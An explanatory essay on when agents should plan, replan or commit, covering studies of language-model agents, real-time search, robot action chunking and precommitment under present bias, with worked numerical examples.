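A language-model agent can generate a new plan before every action, occasionally or never. In ReAct, a common way of prompting agents, the model reasons before every action. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2026) tested other frequencies in two simulated worlds described to the models in text. One was Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft, in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and earns rewards for 22 achievements. In the other, the agent searched for a target in a network of linked nodes but could see only the part of the network around its own position.

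They first tested Llama-3.3-70B without training it further. This model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The table gives its averages in Crafter. Each test used 100 random seeds, which set the details of each game.

| When the model plans | Score | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

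Planning every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps and scored lower. But planning every four steps scored only 0.036 higher than not planning, and used about 20 times as many tokens.

Both worlds pause while the model plans, so planning took no time away from acting. If lost time were the only drawback of planning, p would be 0 and replanning at every step would be best. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that frequent replanning also makes behaviour unstable, because the agent changes direction before finishing anything. In the node search, agents that planned at every step returned to the node they had visited two steps earlier more often than any other agents did. Agents that never planned also doubled back often, so having some plan made agents more consistent.

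In the square-root formula, instability adds to the penalty for each new plan. If planning has a penalty of 4 and the disruption adds 5, the best interval in the original example rises from 4 steps to √(2 × 9/0.5) = 6. Paglieri and colleagues expect better plans to cause less disruption, so the interval could be shorter for a model that plans well.

An intermediate planning frequency was not best for every model. Llama-3.1-8B's performance in Crafter fell sharply as it planned more often. In the node search, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when it planned at most once than when it planned more often. Gemini also scored much lower in Crafter when it planned at every step, partly because it confused the plan marker with markers it had learned to use for reasoning. Some of the apparent harm from frequent planning therefore came from the prompt format.

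### Training a model to choose when to plan

Paglieri and colleagues first tried instructing models to plan only when necessary. This was unreliable, and the models often planned at every step or never. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B in two stages:

1. The 70-billion-parameter model played 1,024 games of Crafter as a teacher. In each game it planned at a fixed interval of between 2 and 12 steps.
2. The smaller model learned to imitate the teacher. It generated a plan and an action at the steps where the teacher had planned, and only an action at the others.
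3. The smaller model then practised by reinforcement learning, with rewards for its results in the game, and chose for itself when to plan.

The first two steps make up the imitation stage. The table shows the results with and without each stage. The number of tokens generated is in brackets.

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | Never plans | Chooses when to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.286 (992) | 0.343 (1,870) |
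| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 (505) | 0.210 (10,819) |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.298 (878) | 0.387 (1,714) |

After both stages, the small model scored 0.387, compared with 0.379 for the untrained 70-billion-parameter model at its best planning frequency. That difference may be due to chance, but the small model also generated 85 per cent fewer tokens, and each token takes less computation in a smaller model. The token counts leave out training, which typically took one to two days on eight processors.

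Without the imitation stage, the model that had the option to plan generated over 10,000 tokens per game and scored lower than the version that never planned. Reinforcement learning improved the model's planning only after the imitation stage had trained it on examples of when and how to plan.

The experiment lacks one important baseline, an equally trained model that replans at the best fixed interval. Comparing the adaptive model with one that never plans shows that planning helps, but not how much of the gain comes from choosing when to plan.

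Paglieri and colleagues offer some evidence that the timing improved. They had another language model, GPT-5 mini, judge the agent's plans before and after reinforcement learning. The share of plans that the agent completed within 15 steps rose from 16 to 20 per cent, and the share that it replaced for a good reason, such as meeting a monster, rose from 35 to 41 per cent. After training, the agent still neither completed the other 39 per cent within 15 steps nor replaced them for a good reason.

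Paglieri and colleagues also tested a penalty for every planning token. The agent then planned less often and more briefly, but its score hardly changed. They suggest that by this stage the model had absorbed much of the strategy and could act well without writing it down. Alternatively, many of the plans may never have helped. In early trials, penalties for frequent planning, long responses and invalid actions often made the agent stop planning altogether. They therefore removed these penalties from the main training, so the agent learned how often to plan without a penalty for the tokens it used.

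Choosing better times to reconsider a plan cannot make up for poor plans. When a person wrote plans for the trained agent, it finished the game by collecting a diamond, which it never did without that help. One such success took about 20 attempts.

The best intervals in these experiments may not suit other agents. In simplified Tileworld, the agent sees everything and pursues one hole at a time, while Crafter pauses while the agent plans. An agent that edits files while other people change them has neither advantage. The stronger models released since Llama 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash may also write plans that stay useful longer, or may not need written plans for tasks this simple, so a designer should retest several intervals after changing the model.

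## Acting while still planning

The game Crafter pauses while the agent plans, but a road or a warehouse keeps changing while an agent thinks. In such settings, an agent can save time by starting on an unfinished plan and working out the rest on the way. It must then decide how much of a plan to commit to before it knows which plan is best.

Suppose the delivery robot needs 10 seconds to find out whether the lobby route or the corridor route is quicker, and the two lead in opposite directions. If it stands still while it searches, it loses 10 seconds. If it sets off towards the lobby and the lobby route is quicker, it loses nothing. If the corridor is quicker, it has to drive back and loses 20 seconds. Setting off is therefore better if the robot is more likely than not to choose the right direction. If both routes start along the same hallway, it should always set off. But if a door locks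 behind it, a wrong start may ruin the delivery.

Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues (2023) describe this trade-off mathematically in *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution*. They find that the general problem is intractable but that some special cases can be solved in polynomial time. Several of their methods did well on test problems derived from real searches.

Earlier work valued a plan as if the agent would finish searching before it acted. Coles, Karpas and colleagues point out in *Concurrent Planning and Execution Using Dispatch-Dependent Values* that this makes the agent too pessimistic. Suppose a lift leaves in 12 seconds, the robot is 6 seconds away from it, and the plan needs 8 more seconds of search. If the robot searches first and then drives, it needs 14 seconds and misses the lift. If it starts driving now and searches on the way, it reaches the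 lift after 6 seconds and finishes searching inside.

### Real-time search

A real-time search has a fixed time in which to choose the agent's next action, and it plans the following one while the agent carries that action out. O’Ceallaigh and Ruml, in *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution*, judge such searches by goal achievement time, which runs from the start of the search until the agent arrives. They build on an algorithm called Dynamic f̂, which repeats these steps until the agent reaches the goal:

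1. It searches ahead from the place where the agent will be when its committed actions end.
2. It updates its estimates of the remaining cost from what it has found.
3. It picks the most promising place at the edge of the search and commits the agent to the whole path there.
4. It sets the time for the next search to the time the agent needs to travel that path.

The f̂ in the name is like the f in A*, but it uses a best guess of the remaining cost instead of a lower bound. Committing to a longer path gives the next search more time, which lets it find an even longer path.

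O’Ceallaigh and Ruml add two decisions. The first is whether to wait. If the agent can stay where it is, the algorithm compares the duration of a pause, t, with the expected benefit of searching during it, B, and waits if B > t. As with Russell and Wefald's value of a computation, searching helps only if it changes the choice, so

B = E[max(x_α − x_β, 0)]

where x_α and x_β are the estimated times to the goal, after more search, for the action that now looks best and for its rival. Suppose the current estimates are 100 and 104 seconds. If further search would move each estimate by about 5 seconds (one standard deviation of a normal distribution), B is 1.3 seconds. If it would move each by about 2 seconds, B is only 0.1.

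O'Ceallaigh and Ruml predict how far the estimates will move by taking the agent's present uncertainty and reducing it according to how far the search will get. This seems backwards, because the estimates cannot move without further search, so the expected movement should grow with the amount of search. They concede that their approximation seems very poor and are surprised that the method works so well.

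The second decision is how much of the path to commit to. An older algorithm, RTA*, always commits to one action, while Dynamic f̂ commits to the whole path. In *When to Commit to an Action in Online Planning*, Gu, Ruml and colleagues call the first policy too conservative and the second too risky. O'Ceallaigh and Ruml's prefix rule commits to the path up to the first point where more search seems worthwhile. It considers only points where the best paths to different parts of the search frontier separate, and it accounts for the work of repeating the search beyond that point.

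They tested the rules on four small maps designed to favour different behaviour. The table gives goal achievement times, in units of one move. The search could examine ten places per move.

| Map | A* | Dynamic f̂ | With the waiting rule | With the prefix rule | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead ends nested inside one another | 166 | 5,322 | 970 | 4,238 | 241 |
| One wall in front of the goal | 102 | 717 | 101 | 441 | 140 |
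| Small obstacles scattered over a large map | 29,578 | 2,997 | 2,997 | 2,997 | 2,997 |
| A winding path with a quicker way round it | 177 | 638 | 161 | 4,794 | 161 |

On the large map, A* searched for 27,180 time units before taking the shortest path of 2,398 moves. The real-time methods set off after one unit and arrived in a tenth of the time, on a path about 25 per cent longer. In the nested dead ends, the time estimates were misleading, and agents that set off at once repeatedly covered the same ground. The waiting rule did well on both kinds of map because it paused often in the dead ends and hardly at all among the scattered obstacles. The prefix rule alone was much less reliable, and on the winding path it made Dynamic f̂ more than seven times slower.

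The larger tests used a map from the video game *Dragon Age: Origins*, the 15-puzzle, a platform game and a traffic-crossing game. O'Ceallaigh and Ruml varied the search speed from 100 to a million places per action. The waiting rule was clearly better on the 15-puzzle and slightly better on the map when search was slow. The prefix rule was clearly better only in traffic, where the agent could not wait. The combined algorithm did about as well as the better rule in each domain.

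These tests limited the number of places searched instead of the time, so they left out the time spent on the two decisions. O'Ceallaigh and Ruml think that time is negligible for the decision about waiting but are less sure about the one about prefixes. The domains were also fully visible and free of chance events, so the agents never faced surprises.

### Plans that expire during planning

A planner often works on several unfinished plans at once, and some may stop being usable before it completes them. *Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire*, by Shperberg, Coles and colleagues, gives the example of an agent that can reach the airport by bus or taxi. The agent should work on the bus plan only if it can finish planning before the bus leaves. If two plans each need five more minutes of computation and both expire in six, the agent should choose one, because sharing the time equally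 would complete neither.

Suppose plan A, which uses a bus, needs 6 more seconds of planning and expires in 7 seconds. Plan B, which uses a taxi, needs 3 more seconds of planning and expires in 10.

| Order of work | Plan A ready | Plan B ready | Usable plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 6 s | 9 s | Both |
| B, then A | 9 s, too late | 3 s | B only |
| One second each in turn, starting with A | 9 s, too late | 6 s | B only |

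Completing both plans, A and B, matters if either might not work. If A works with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.5, independently, the agent has at least one working plan with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If it starts acting on B and this rules out A, the probability is only 0.5.

In general, the agent wants to maximise 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability that plan i is ready in time and works. This is the same as minimising Σ log(1 − pᵢ). Shperberg and colleagues noticed that the result matches a known job scheduling problem, in which every job must finish by its deadline and the manager can pay to make a job run faster. The logarithm of a plan's failure probability corresponds to the payment.

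An existing job-scheduling algorithm can therefore find the best order quickly if the agent knows the deadlines and each extra second lowers the logarithm by no more than the one before. Their own version works backwards from the latest deadline, like Boddy and Dean's procedure. Without diminishing returns, the problem is NP-hard even when the deadlines are known. Real planners usually don't have diminishing returns, because a plan has almost no chance of being ready until the planner has worked on it for some time.

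For these cases, Shperberg and colleagues propose a greedy rule that gives the next unit of time to the plan with the highest score:

scoreᵢ = α / E[Dᵢ] − log(1 − fᵢ(eᵢ)) / eᵢ

E[Dᵢ] is the expected deadline, and fᵢ(t) is the probability of success if the planner works on plan i alone for t seconds from now. eᵢ is the running time that maximizes the second term, which favours plans that gain the most per second. α sets how much urgency counts. In the example, the second term is 0.15 for plan A and 0.23 for plan B. If α is 0, the rule starts with B and loses A. It starts with A only if α is above about 1.8.

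The experiments used 2 to 100 unfinished plans. Some distributions were artificial, and others came from a planner for a robot logistics competition. Each test had 500 attempts, and the table shows the average share of attempts in which the agent completed a plan in time.

| Method | Known deadlines | Uncertain deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 82% | 73% |
| Job-scheduling method | 78% | 41% |
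| Most promising plan first | 58% | 45% |
| Equal turns | 33% | 39% |
| Random | 35% | 41% |

In the few two-plan cases small enough to solve exactly, the greedy rule achieved about 90 to 95 per cent of the best policy's score. The job-scheduling method beat the greedy rule when the method's conditions held, with 99 per cent against 81 for 100 plans. Shperberg and colleagues reported only the best setting of each method, which for the greedy rule was an α of 0. Urgency therefore added nothing on average in these tests, although the bus example shows that ignoring it can lose a plan. They also measured the schedulers' running time separately instead of deducting it from the deadlines, which favours the greedy rule because it was the slowest of the practical methods.

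### Robots that move in chunks

Many robots now run vision-language-action models, which generate movements from camera images and a written instruction. These models usually generate a chunk of actions at a time. The robot carries out some of them, then the model generates a new chunk from new images.

Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, describe a trade-off in how many actions a robot carries out from one planned sequence, or chunk, before switching to the next. Carrying out many actions keeps the movement consistent, but the robot cannot react to anything new until they are finished. If it switches after only a few, it responds sooner but may keep changing strategy. For instance, one chunk may take an arm over an obstacle and the next may take it underneath. Switching between them mid-movement jerks the arm, and averaging the two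 may steer it into the obstacle.

Generating a chunk also takes time. π0.5, the model Black and colleagues used, generates 50 actions of 20 milliseconds each, so a chunk covers one second. If the robot carries out 25 actions and then waits about 90 milliseconds for the next chunk, it stands still for 15 per cent of the time. With another 200 milliseconds of delay, it stands still for 37 per cent. A robot that doesn't generate chunks while acting could avoid pauses only by generating each chunk between two actions, which *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) calls practically unattainable.

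Real-time chunking, the method that Black and colleagues propose, generates the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one:

1. The program estimates the delay from the longest of its recent delays. Suppose this is six actions.
2. It starts generating a chunk from the latest observation, but fixes the first six actions to those the robot will carry out in the meantime.
3. It steers the next 19 actions towards the old chunk, with less and less force the further ahead they lie. These can still change in response to the new observation.
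4. It generates the last 25 actions freely, because the old chunk doesn't reach that far.
5. When the new chunk is ready, the robot continues from its seventh action.

The robot thus commits only to the actions it cannot avoid taking. Black and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated tasks such as throwing, catching and balancing, with chunks of eight actions and delays of up to four. Real-time chunking performed best under delay, and its success rate rose steadily as the robot switched chunks more often. Averaging overlapping chunks did poorly even with no delay.

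They then ran 480 trials with a two-armed robot on six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match and folding shirts. They measured the share of a task completed per unit of time, with the normal delay and with 100 or 200 milliseconds added. Real-time chunking had the highest average at every delay, and its average did not fall as the delay grew. Pausing between chunks became steadily worse. With either added delay, averaging made the arms shake enough to trigger the robot's safety stop.

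Real-time chunking also finished tasks sooner when Black and colleagues subtracted the pauses, so part of the gain came from making fewer mistakes. Its advantage was large on the candle task, the only one that allowed no second attempt. The method takes longer to compute each chunk, 97 milliseconds compared with 76.

A short delay may do little harm if the robot does not need quick reactions. *VLASH* (2025), which presents another method for overlapping computation and movement, gives success rates on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in general object handling:

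| Model | No overlap | Delay of 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.8% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 94.6% |
| SmolVLA | 79.0% | 77.1% | 78.1% | 79.1% |

Performance also depends on how many actions the model generates in each chunk, not only on how many of them the robot carries out. In *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), three methods solved more simulated tasks with chunks of 16 actions than with chunks of 30, at every delay from 0 to 8 steps. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of predicting further ahead.

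### Language models in a moving world

A language model that reasons at length faces much longer delays. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built three games that keep moving while the model reasons. The agent crosses traffic in *Freeway*, steers a growing snake to food that soon disappears in *Snake*, and cooks with a partner in *Overcooked*. The game advances one step each time the agent generates a fixed number of tokens, which the researchers set between 4,000 and 32,000. If the agent has not chosen an action by then, the game uses a default, such as continuing in the same direction.

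The study compared a fast responder, DeepSeek-V3, which chose an action at every step, with a slow planner, DeepSeek-R1, which reasoned for as long as it took to finish and then issued several actions. A third design, AgileThinker, runs both at once. The planner reasons continuously about the last game state it received. Near the end of each step, the responder reads the latest game state and the planner's reasoning so far, finished or not, and chooses an action. The table gives average scores in *Snake* at medium difficulty, where 1 is the best score any agent achieved.

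| Tokens per step | Responder alone | Planner alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 16,000 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| 8,000 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| 4,000 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

The planner and responder together did best at the two middle speeds. In the slowest game, the planner usually had time to finish, and the responder's choices made the result worse. In the fastest, the planner's unfinished reasoning seems to have distracted the responder. On its own, the planner failed because it followed plans for a position the snake had already left. In one case, the snake kept moving while the model reasoned, then hit a wall by following the old plan.

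Wen and colleagues conclude that the pair consistently outperforms either model alone as difficulty and time pressure rise. This is true on average across the three games, but not in the fastest version of *Snake*. The pair also used more computation, because the responder generated tokens in addition to the planner's. In a test that measured time by the clock instead of in tokens, the pair still scored highest in all three games, but each step lasted six minutes, which is far too slow for a robot in traffic.

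The responder's share of each step needs tuning. It has no time to use the planner's reasoning if it starts too late, and it finishes before the planner's later ideas arrive if it starts too early. With 8,000 tokens per step, the best budget for the responder was about 5,000 tokens in *Freeway* and 2,000 in the other games.

A designer can instead train one model to do both jobs. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on versions of the games *Frogger* and *Snake* that advanced every 50 to 400 tokens. They made three changes to the usual training:

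- The game kept moving while the model reasoned.
- The program inserted each new state of the game into the model's reasoning as it happened.
- Training started with 1,600 tokens per update and cut the allowance in stages. To reach 50 tokens, each of the 16 cuts was about 20 per cent.

They compared this model with a second trained in a game that paused and a third that had to act before every update. The table gives each model's win rate on a *Frogger* task that none of them had trained on.

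| Tokens per update | Trained in a paused game | Forced to act at every update | Trained in real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 49.2% | 97.2% | 94.6% |
| 200 | 8.0% | 27.8% | 91.8% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 27.3% | 88.3% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 24.2% | 69.3% |

The model trained in a paused game lost only when a car hit the frog while the model was still reasoning. The model with a forced deadline lost only by choosing bad moves. The model trained in real time made both kinds of mistake, but far fewer in total.

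On familiar tasks in *Snake*, inserting new states raised the score from 0.56 to 0.94 at 200 tokens per update, but only from 0.54 to 0.57 at 100. The gradual cuts then raised the score at 100 tokens to 0.90. New states therefore helped little at the faster speed until the model had also learned to use them quickly.

Schneider and colleagues also tested AgileThinker with the model trained in a paused game, and it averaged only 18 per cent of the available reward on the unfamiliar tasks. This does not refute Wen and colleagues' results, because Schneider and colleagues' games moved at least ten times as fast and nobody had trained the small model to work in a pair. The gradual training requires a game whose speed the designer can set, so it cannot be done in the physical world.

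### When a stale plan does harm

Planning while acting saves the most time when the agent's first actions suit every plan it is still considering, or when it can easily undo them. Planning this way also needs spare computing power. On a robot with one busy processor, a background planner may delay the program that steers.

A robot that stops to plan stays where the planner assumed it would be, but doors keep opening and closing. If a door changes at random about once a minute, it has a 15 per cent chance of changing during 10 seconds of planning and a 63 per cent chance during a minute of planning, whether or not the robot is moving.

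The remedy depends on whether the agent can predict the change. It can usually predict its own movement, because it knows which actions it has committed to. It can also plan for where a car will be if the car keeps a steady speed. It cannot predict a person stepping out of a doorway, so it needs a component that checks its surroundings again just before it acts, such as AgileThinker's responder. Running a pair of models is worthwhile when the planner's output stays useful for longer than it takes to produce, which may be true of a route to a distant room but not of the timing of a step into traffic.

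A designer can measure the harm from stale information in a simulator, as *FutureRTC* (2026) does for robot arms. The simulator keeps the delay but gives the model the observation and robot position from the moment its actions will start, along with the actions the robot will carry out until then. In that test, the success rate at every delay matched the rate with no delay, so all the harm came from outdated information. If a robot with perfect information still does worse than it does without a delay, there is another fault, possibly jerks where one chunk of actions meets the next.

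## Binding later choices in advance

An agent that checks its surroundings just before it acts is less likely to follow an outdated plan. But it then makes its final choice when it has the least time to think and the most tempting option may be within reach. An agent can guard against a bad choice at that moment by precommitting, which means restricting its later options in advance or attaching penalties to them.

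Ordinary commitment saves an agent from weighing its options again but leaves them open. A robot that has committed to the lobby route can still take the corridor if it reconsiders. An agent that expects to choose worse later can also restrict its later choices. The robot could delete the corridor from its map so that it can no longer choose that route, or agree to lose 60 points for entering the corridor so that it will do so only for a larger gain. The philosopher Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast before the ship came within earshot of the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths.

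*Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) points out that removing options can never help an agent whose preferences are consistent over time, but the agents it models calculate perfectly. An agent with limited computation and consistent preferences can still gain from binding itself if it will deliberate less well later.

### Preferences that reverse

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 6 at time 2 or wait for a reward of 10 at time 3, and it counts every future reward at half its value, however distant. At time 1, the two rewards are worth 3 and 5, so the agent plans to wait. At time 2, the 6 is immediate and counts in full, while the 10 still counts as 5. The agent takes the 6, although it has learned nothing new.

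At time 1, removing the 6 raises the agent's expected value from 3 to 5, so the agent should be willing to give up as much as 2 to remove it. A penalty of more than 1 for taking the 6 would also work, because the 6 would then be worth less than 5 at time 2. Either restriction is risky if the 10 may disappear. If it disappears after time 2 with probability p, an agent without the 6 expects 5(1 − p) instead of 3, so removing the 6 helps only if p is below 40 per cent.

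Economists call this pattern present bias. Impatience alone does not produce it. If the agent halved a reward's value for each step of delay, the 6 and the 10 would be worth 3 and 2.5 at time 1, and 6 and 5 at time 2. At time 1 the agent would plan to take the 6, and at time 2 it would still choose it.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

A naive chooser plans as if it will keep its present preferences, and is wrong. A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices correctly and does the best it can given those choices. A resolute chooser, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended in 1990, carries out its plan even when its preferences at the time favour something else. Suppose each can pay 1 at time 1 to remove the 6:

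| Chooser | What it expects to do at time 2 | Does it pay? | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Wait for the 10 | No | 6 |
| Sophisticated | Take the 6 unless it is gone | Yes | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Resolute | Wait for the 10 | No | 10 |

The resolute chooser does best because it doesn't need to restrict its later options. But this assumes that it can act against its preferences at time 2, and precommitment is meant for agents that can't do that.

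An agent that foresees its later choices but cannot bind them can do worse than one that lacks this foresight. Suppose rewards of 4, 6, 9 and 13.5 become available on four successive days, the agent can take only one, and it again values future rewards at half. The naive chooser plans to wait for the 13.5, but on day 3 it prefers 9 at once to 6.75 and takes the 9. The sophisticated chooser works backwards. It knows that it would take the 9 on day 3, so on day 2 it would prefer 6 at once to 4.5, half of the 9. On day 1 it therefore compares 4 at once with 3, half of the 6, and takes the 4. If it could rule out taking the first three rewards on day 1, it would get the 13.5, and the value it expects on that day would rise from 4 to 6.75.

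Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, prove that such gaps can grow exponentially with the size of the task. Let b be the factor by which an agent overweights the present, which is 2 in these examples. A naive agent always collects at least 1/b of the best possible reward, while a sophisticated one may collect only an exponentially small share. The ranking reverses when the agent must minimise costs. A sophisticated agent incurs at most b times the lowest possible cost, while a naive agent's cost can grow exponentially.

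An agent may also misjudge its own bias, b. When the task is to minimise costs, an agent that underestimates b can do as badly as a naive one. If it overestimates b, its total cost is at most its estimate times the lowest possible cost. A designer who is unsure how biased an agent is should therefore have it plan with a high estimate.

Kleinberg and colleagues also compare ways a sophisticated agent collecting rewards can improve its later choices. Adding extra rewards to later steps at its own expense may leave it with an exponentially small share. Deleting a small fraction of the possible steps works much better, as does a shortcut that passes up early rewards to reach a large one. With shortcuts, the agent can always get at least 1/(bn) of the best reward, where n is the number of states in the task.

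### Closing a road in advance

Kleinberg and Oren represent a task as a network of states, with a cost for each step. In one of their examples, an agent that counts future costs at half has three ways to reach its goal:

| Route | Cost of each step | True total | Total as it appears at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through A | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 |
| Through C, then D | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 |
| Through C, then E | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 |

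A naive agent sets off for C, intending to continue through D. At C, the rest of the journey appears to total 8 + 4 = 12 through D and 2 + 8 = 10 through E, so the agent switches to E. Its whole journey totals 26.

A sophisticated agent foresees the change and still goes to C, because 17 looks better than 18. It will close the road from C to E beforehand if it can, which lowers the cost to 24. It would not agree to close the road to C, even though that would lower the cost to 20, because the route through A looks worse to it. An agent binds itself according to its preferences at that moment, which may already be biased.

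Someone else can impose a better restriction. In another of Kleinberg and Oren's examples, a student with the same bias has three weeks to complete two projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both, and finishing the course is worth 16. She puts off both projects until the last week, then drops out because the effort of 9 exceeds the reward, which her bias halves to 8. If the instructor requires one project by the end of the second week, she finishes the course.

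### Discounting that keeps plans consistent

A designer can often prevent preference reversals by choosing a suitable discounting scheme. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, let the weight of each reward depend on when it arrives and on how long the agent has been running. They prove that an agent's plans stay consistent in every environment exactly when

d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for every t from k onwards

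Here d(k, t) is the weight the agent gives at time k to a reward at time t, and α(k) is a number that may depend on k but not on t. The ratio between the weights of two future rewards must therefore stay the same as the rewards approach. In the example with the 6 and the 10, the weights are ½ and ½ at time 1 but 1 and ½ at time 2, so the condition fails.

| Scheme | Weight of a reward | Consistent? |
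|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Falls by the same factor with each step of delay | Yes |
| Fixed lifetime | Full until a set date, then zero | Yes |
| Constant horizon | Full for the next H steps, then zero | No |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ × delay), for some positive κ | No |

The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that geometric discounting is the only time-consistent scheme in which the weight given to a reward depends solely on its delay.

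A constant horizon matters for limited agents because many planners search to a fixed depth. Suppose an agent counts only the current step and the next, and can stop at any step for a reward that starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3, 3/4 and so on. It always prefers to wait one more step for the slightly larger reward, so it never collects anything. Lattimore and Hutter note that game programs often search to a fixed depth but seldom seem to have serious trouble of this kind, presumably because few games reward delay like this. They also prove that small changes in the weights from one step to the next cause only small losses, so cutting off a consistent scheme at a large enough depth does little harm.

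*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes time inconsistency to bad planning, in which the agent wrongly anticipates its own actions. This describes the naive agent well, but the sophisticated agent in the network anticipates its actions correctly and, with no way to bind itself, still pays 26.

### Deciding before the rush

Even if its preferences never change, an agent may deliberate worse under pressure. Suppose a robot choosing between two loading bays picks the better one 90 per cent of the time if it decides overnight, but 60 per cent of the time if it decides on arrival, with vehicles queuing behind it. The bay that is better overnight has a probability s of being the worse one by the time the robot arrives.

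A robot that binds itself to its overnight choice is right in two cases. Either it chose correctly and nothing switched, or it chose wrongly and the switch made its choice correct. Its chance of being right is therefore

0.9(1 − s) + 0.1s = 0.9 − 0.8s

Binding is better than choosing on arrival if 0.9 − 0.8s > 0.6, so s must be below 0.3/0.8, or 37.5 per cent. More generally, if a calm choice is right with probability c and a rushed one with probability r, and c is above one half, the threshold is

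s < (c − r) / (2c − 1)

If rushed choices were right 80 per cent of the time, the threshold would fall to 12.5 per cent. The formula also assumes that every mistake does equal harm and that binding uses no resources. If a mistake did twice as much harm after a switch, the original threshold of 37.5 per cent would fall to 23 per cent.

If the robot sticks to its overnight choice, it gets the same result without precommitment. Precommitment helps only if the robot would otherwise reconsider under pressure.

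### Who judges the escape clause

An escape clause releases the agent from a restriction under stated conditions. For example, the robot could bind itself to a bay unless the better bay has switched, in which case it takes the other. The value of the clause depends on how accurately a switch can be detected. The table compares a sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time with the rushed robot's own judgement, which is right 60 per cent of the time. Their errors are assumed to be independent of errors in the overnight choice.

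| Chance of a switch | No escape | Clause judged by sensor | Clause judged by rushed robot | No binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 74% | 58% | 60% |
| 30% | 66% | 74% | 58% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 74% | 58% | 60% |

With the sensor, the robot is right when the overnight choice and the sensor are both right or both wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent of the time. The clause beats strict binding once the chance of a switch is above 20 per cent. If the rushed robot applies the clause itself, it does worse than if it had never bound itself, because it combines a hurried judgement with an overnight choice that may also be wrong.

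Changing preferences cause a different failure. Suppose the agent may take the 6 if the 10 has become unavailable. At time 2 it prefers the 6 anyway, so it gains by declaring the 10 unavailable whether or not it is. Ulysses dealt with this problem by telling his crew to tighten the ropes if he begged for release.

Designers of artificial agents can easily overlook who judges whether a commitment may end. In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) specify when an agent may drop a goal, but their relativised commitments still depend on the agent's own beliefs. If pressure distorts those beliefs, the agent drops the commitment too easily. A release condition based on a sensor reading, a date or another agent's approval is harder for the agent to misapply.

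### Bratman's two-tier rule

Bratman's account of stable intentions has two tiers. Long-term results justify habits about when to reconsider, and those habits justify keeping a particular intention. Bratman recognises that this invites an objection the philosopher J. J. C. Smart made to similar theories in ethics. Suppose a rule of keeping promises has good results overall, but breaking one promise to a person who died on a desert island would do more good. Someone who accepts the rule only for its results seems to have no reason to follow it here, and Smart called following it anyway "superstitious rule-worship".

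Bratman answers by restricting the habits to unclear cases. If someone arrives at a theatre and finds the tickets cost more than expected, a reasonable habit may lead them to go in without reconsidering. If changing the plan would obviously be worth the effort, they should reconsider, unless they have a special reason to distrust their own judgement. The robot at the loading bay has such a reason, because it knows that its rushed choices are often wrong.

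Bratman conjectures that the unrestricted rule may be appropriate for artificial planners. A designer can build in the strategy for reconsidering plans that works best in the long run, even if it sometimes keeps the agent to a plan that is obviously worse. The designer reasons about consequences only once, when choosing the strategy. A person who follows the same strategy has to accept both that its consequences justify it and that they should ignore consequences now.

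This contrast depends more on what the agent can do than on what it is made of. Smart's objection applies to any agent that seeks a justification both for its rules and for each of its actions. A simple controller does neither, but a program that can examine and revise its own rules might do both. The designer would then have to prevent it from revising its rules during the task, or give it a justification that it would still accept when it acts. Bratman (2016) treats the two-tier account as one of several explanations of why plans should be stable, and develops a different one.

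### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, is a hard test for any rule about keeping intentions. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you have the intention at midnight, the money will be in your account by morning, and you need not drink the toxin to keep it. Kavka rules out external incentives and tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, so you cannot precommit.

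A sophisticated chooser foresees that it will refuse to drink in the afternoon, when drinking would only make it ill, so at midnight it cannot form the intention to drink. In McClennen's version, a machine also tests whether the chooser can carry out the intention, so a naive chooser that sincerely expects to drink fails too. A resolute chooser passes, receives the money and drinks.

McClennen argues that Bratman's framework supports drinking. Plans are valuable partly because they coordinate what an agent does at different times, and a policy of drinking coordinates what the agent does tonight with what it does tomorrow. Bratman agrees that coordination is valuable but thinks a reflective person should reconsider in the afternoon, when drinking would obviously be silly. He allows that McClennen's strategy may still be right for an artificial planner.

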